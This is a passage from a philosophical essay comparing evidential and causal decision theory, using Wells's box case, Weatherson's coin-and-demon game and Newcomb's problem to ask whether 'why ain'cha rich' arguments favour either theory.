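An EDT agent that looks will therefore pay for the box whatever it sees and lose an average of $2,000. Before looking, it would rather take the box for free, which is worth $1,000. Since it knows what it will do if it looks, it pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000. Both agents had the same chances on the coin flip, so Wells concludes that the EDT agent is poorer because it chose badly.

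Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that the example can be turned into four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. As Weatherson explains the objection, the agents don't start in equivalent situations, because the EDT agent expects to use EDT later and the CDT agent expects to use CDT. Weatherson thinks this objection would also undermine the argument for taking one box. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent believes its opaque box is empty and the EDT agent believes its own is full, so their situations aren't equivalent either.

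Another defence of EDT is that the EDT agent loses money only because it can't bind itself to a plan. If it could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, it would do so and earn as much as the CDT agent. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind itself either, so the inability to bind can't explain why the CDT agent does better. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also denies that a theory's bad results can be excused if they arise only for agents that can't bind themselves.

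Wells's case is stronger than the baseball bets because neither agent's choice is correlated with how the first coin landed. But the EDT agent does badly only by the standards it had before it saw the light. After it sees the light, paying for the box is the better act by its new credences, so the case counts against EDT only if the earlier standards matter.

In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe decides that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. By that measure, two-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem, because each adds $1,000 to what the predictor left. But a one-boxer who thinks the choice makes a difference to the million will count the million as wealth created too.

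### Judging a theory before the problem arises

Weatherson describes a game that separates the best choice from the best theory to have adopted. A fair coin lands, and a player who sees it says "up" or "down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon is almost perfect at predicting the player's plan for heads and for tails. The player gets:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
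|---|---|---|
| Heads, says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says "down" | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible player says "up" after heads. Suppose the coin lands tails. If the player's plan is to say "up" both times, the demon learns nothing from hearing it and guesses at random, so "up" is worth an average of 34. If the plan is to say "down" after tails, the demon works out how the coin landed, and "down" is worth 44. EDT therefore recommends "down". But the demon can then also tell when the coin lands heads, so the player gets 40 after heads and 42 on average.

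On Gallow's version of CDT, the player says "up" after tails as well. This gains 12 over "down" if the demon expected "up", and loses only 4 if the demon expected "down". The demon then always guesses at random, and the player averages 127. (Some other versions of CDT, including Arntzenius's, agree with EDT here.)

If the prize of 400 were less than 60, the EDT player would do better on average. Yet that prize is available only after heads, when both players say "up", and it is irrelevant to what either theory recommends after tails. Weatherson infers that a comparison of average wealth tests which theory would have been best to adopt at the start, while EDT and CDT are both about what to do now. He therefore thinks EDT's supporters can't consistently use the argument from riches.

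Causal decision theorists can accept that an agent benefits from becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view on which, before the prediction, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, though taking one box remains irrational. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one box at that stage should do so.

The philosopher Preston Greene proposes choosing between decision theories by how successful their followers are. Agents who follow evidential decision theory get rich in Newcomb's problem, but he doesn't think this vindicates the theory, because their success doesn't carry over to other problems. He wants a theory whose followers do well in general, and mentions functional decision theory as an improvement on Meacham's cohesive decision theory.

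A test of this kind needs a list of problems and an estimate of how common each is. With a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent gets on average $979,000 more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and $2,000 less in Wells's. If agents faced only these two problems, EDT would come out ahead unless Wells's was more than about 490 times as common. If agents mostly met hosts like the one at Schwarz's dinner, the best theory would be whichever one the hosts preferred.

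The test also needs probabilities. Suppose the sceptical agent could choose its policy before the prediction. It would still plan to take both boxes, since by its credences this policy is worth $1,000 more. Someone who knew the predictor's accuracy would advise it to plan to take only one. If the test uses the real frequencies, its verdict doesn't depend on what the agent believes, but the agent has to estimate those frequencies to apply it. If the test uses the agent's credences, it is the Bayesian standard applied at an earlier time. The phrase "expected results" is also open to dispute, since the Stanford Encyclopedia cites Andrew Bacon's argument that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value.

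### Whether the credences are necessary or sufficient

According to the original claim, non-causal procedures succeed *only* because the agent's credences supply the correlation. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes one box only if its credences meet the threshold, but an agent can get the million without such credences. Someone who takes one box out of habit gets it if the predictor knows about the habit, and so does a CDT agent who wrongly thinks the boxes are rigged. Even the sceptical agent gets $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases in which an accurate predictor makes a mistake.

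The agent's credences are not sufficient for good results either. If the predictor is only guessing, the trusting agent finds the box empty half the time, however confident it is. With an accurate predictor, the agent's credences lead it to take one box, but the box is likely to be full because of the predictor's method.

The gift game is different because the other agent's credences can take the place of the predictor's accuracy. If a false rumour convinces two unrelated EDT agents that they are alike, their credences together are enough to produce the good result, though one agent's alone are not. Credences aren't necessary for cooperation, since two copies of FairBot cooperate because each proves that the other will.

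The agent's credences can also influence whether the predictor fills the opaque box. Suppose the predictor scanned the sceptical agent's brain yesterday, saw that the agent thought the predictions were no better than guesses, and concluded that the agent would take both boxes. A causal decision theorist can agree that this belief cost the agent a million, because the predictor would have filled the box if the agent had trusted it yesterday. But if the scan was accurate and the agent started trusting the predictor only this morning, the agent would take only the opaque box and find it empty.
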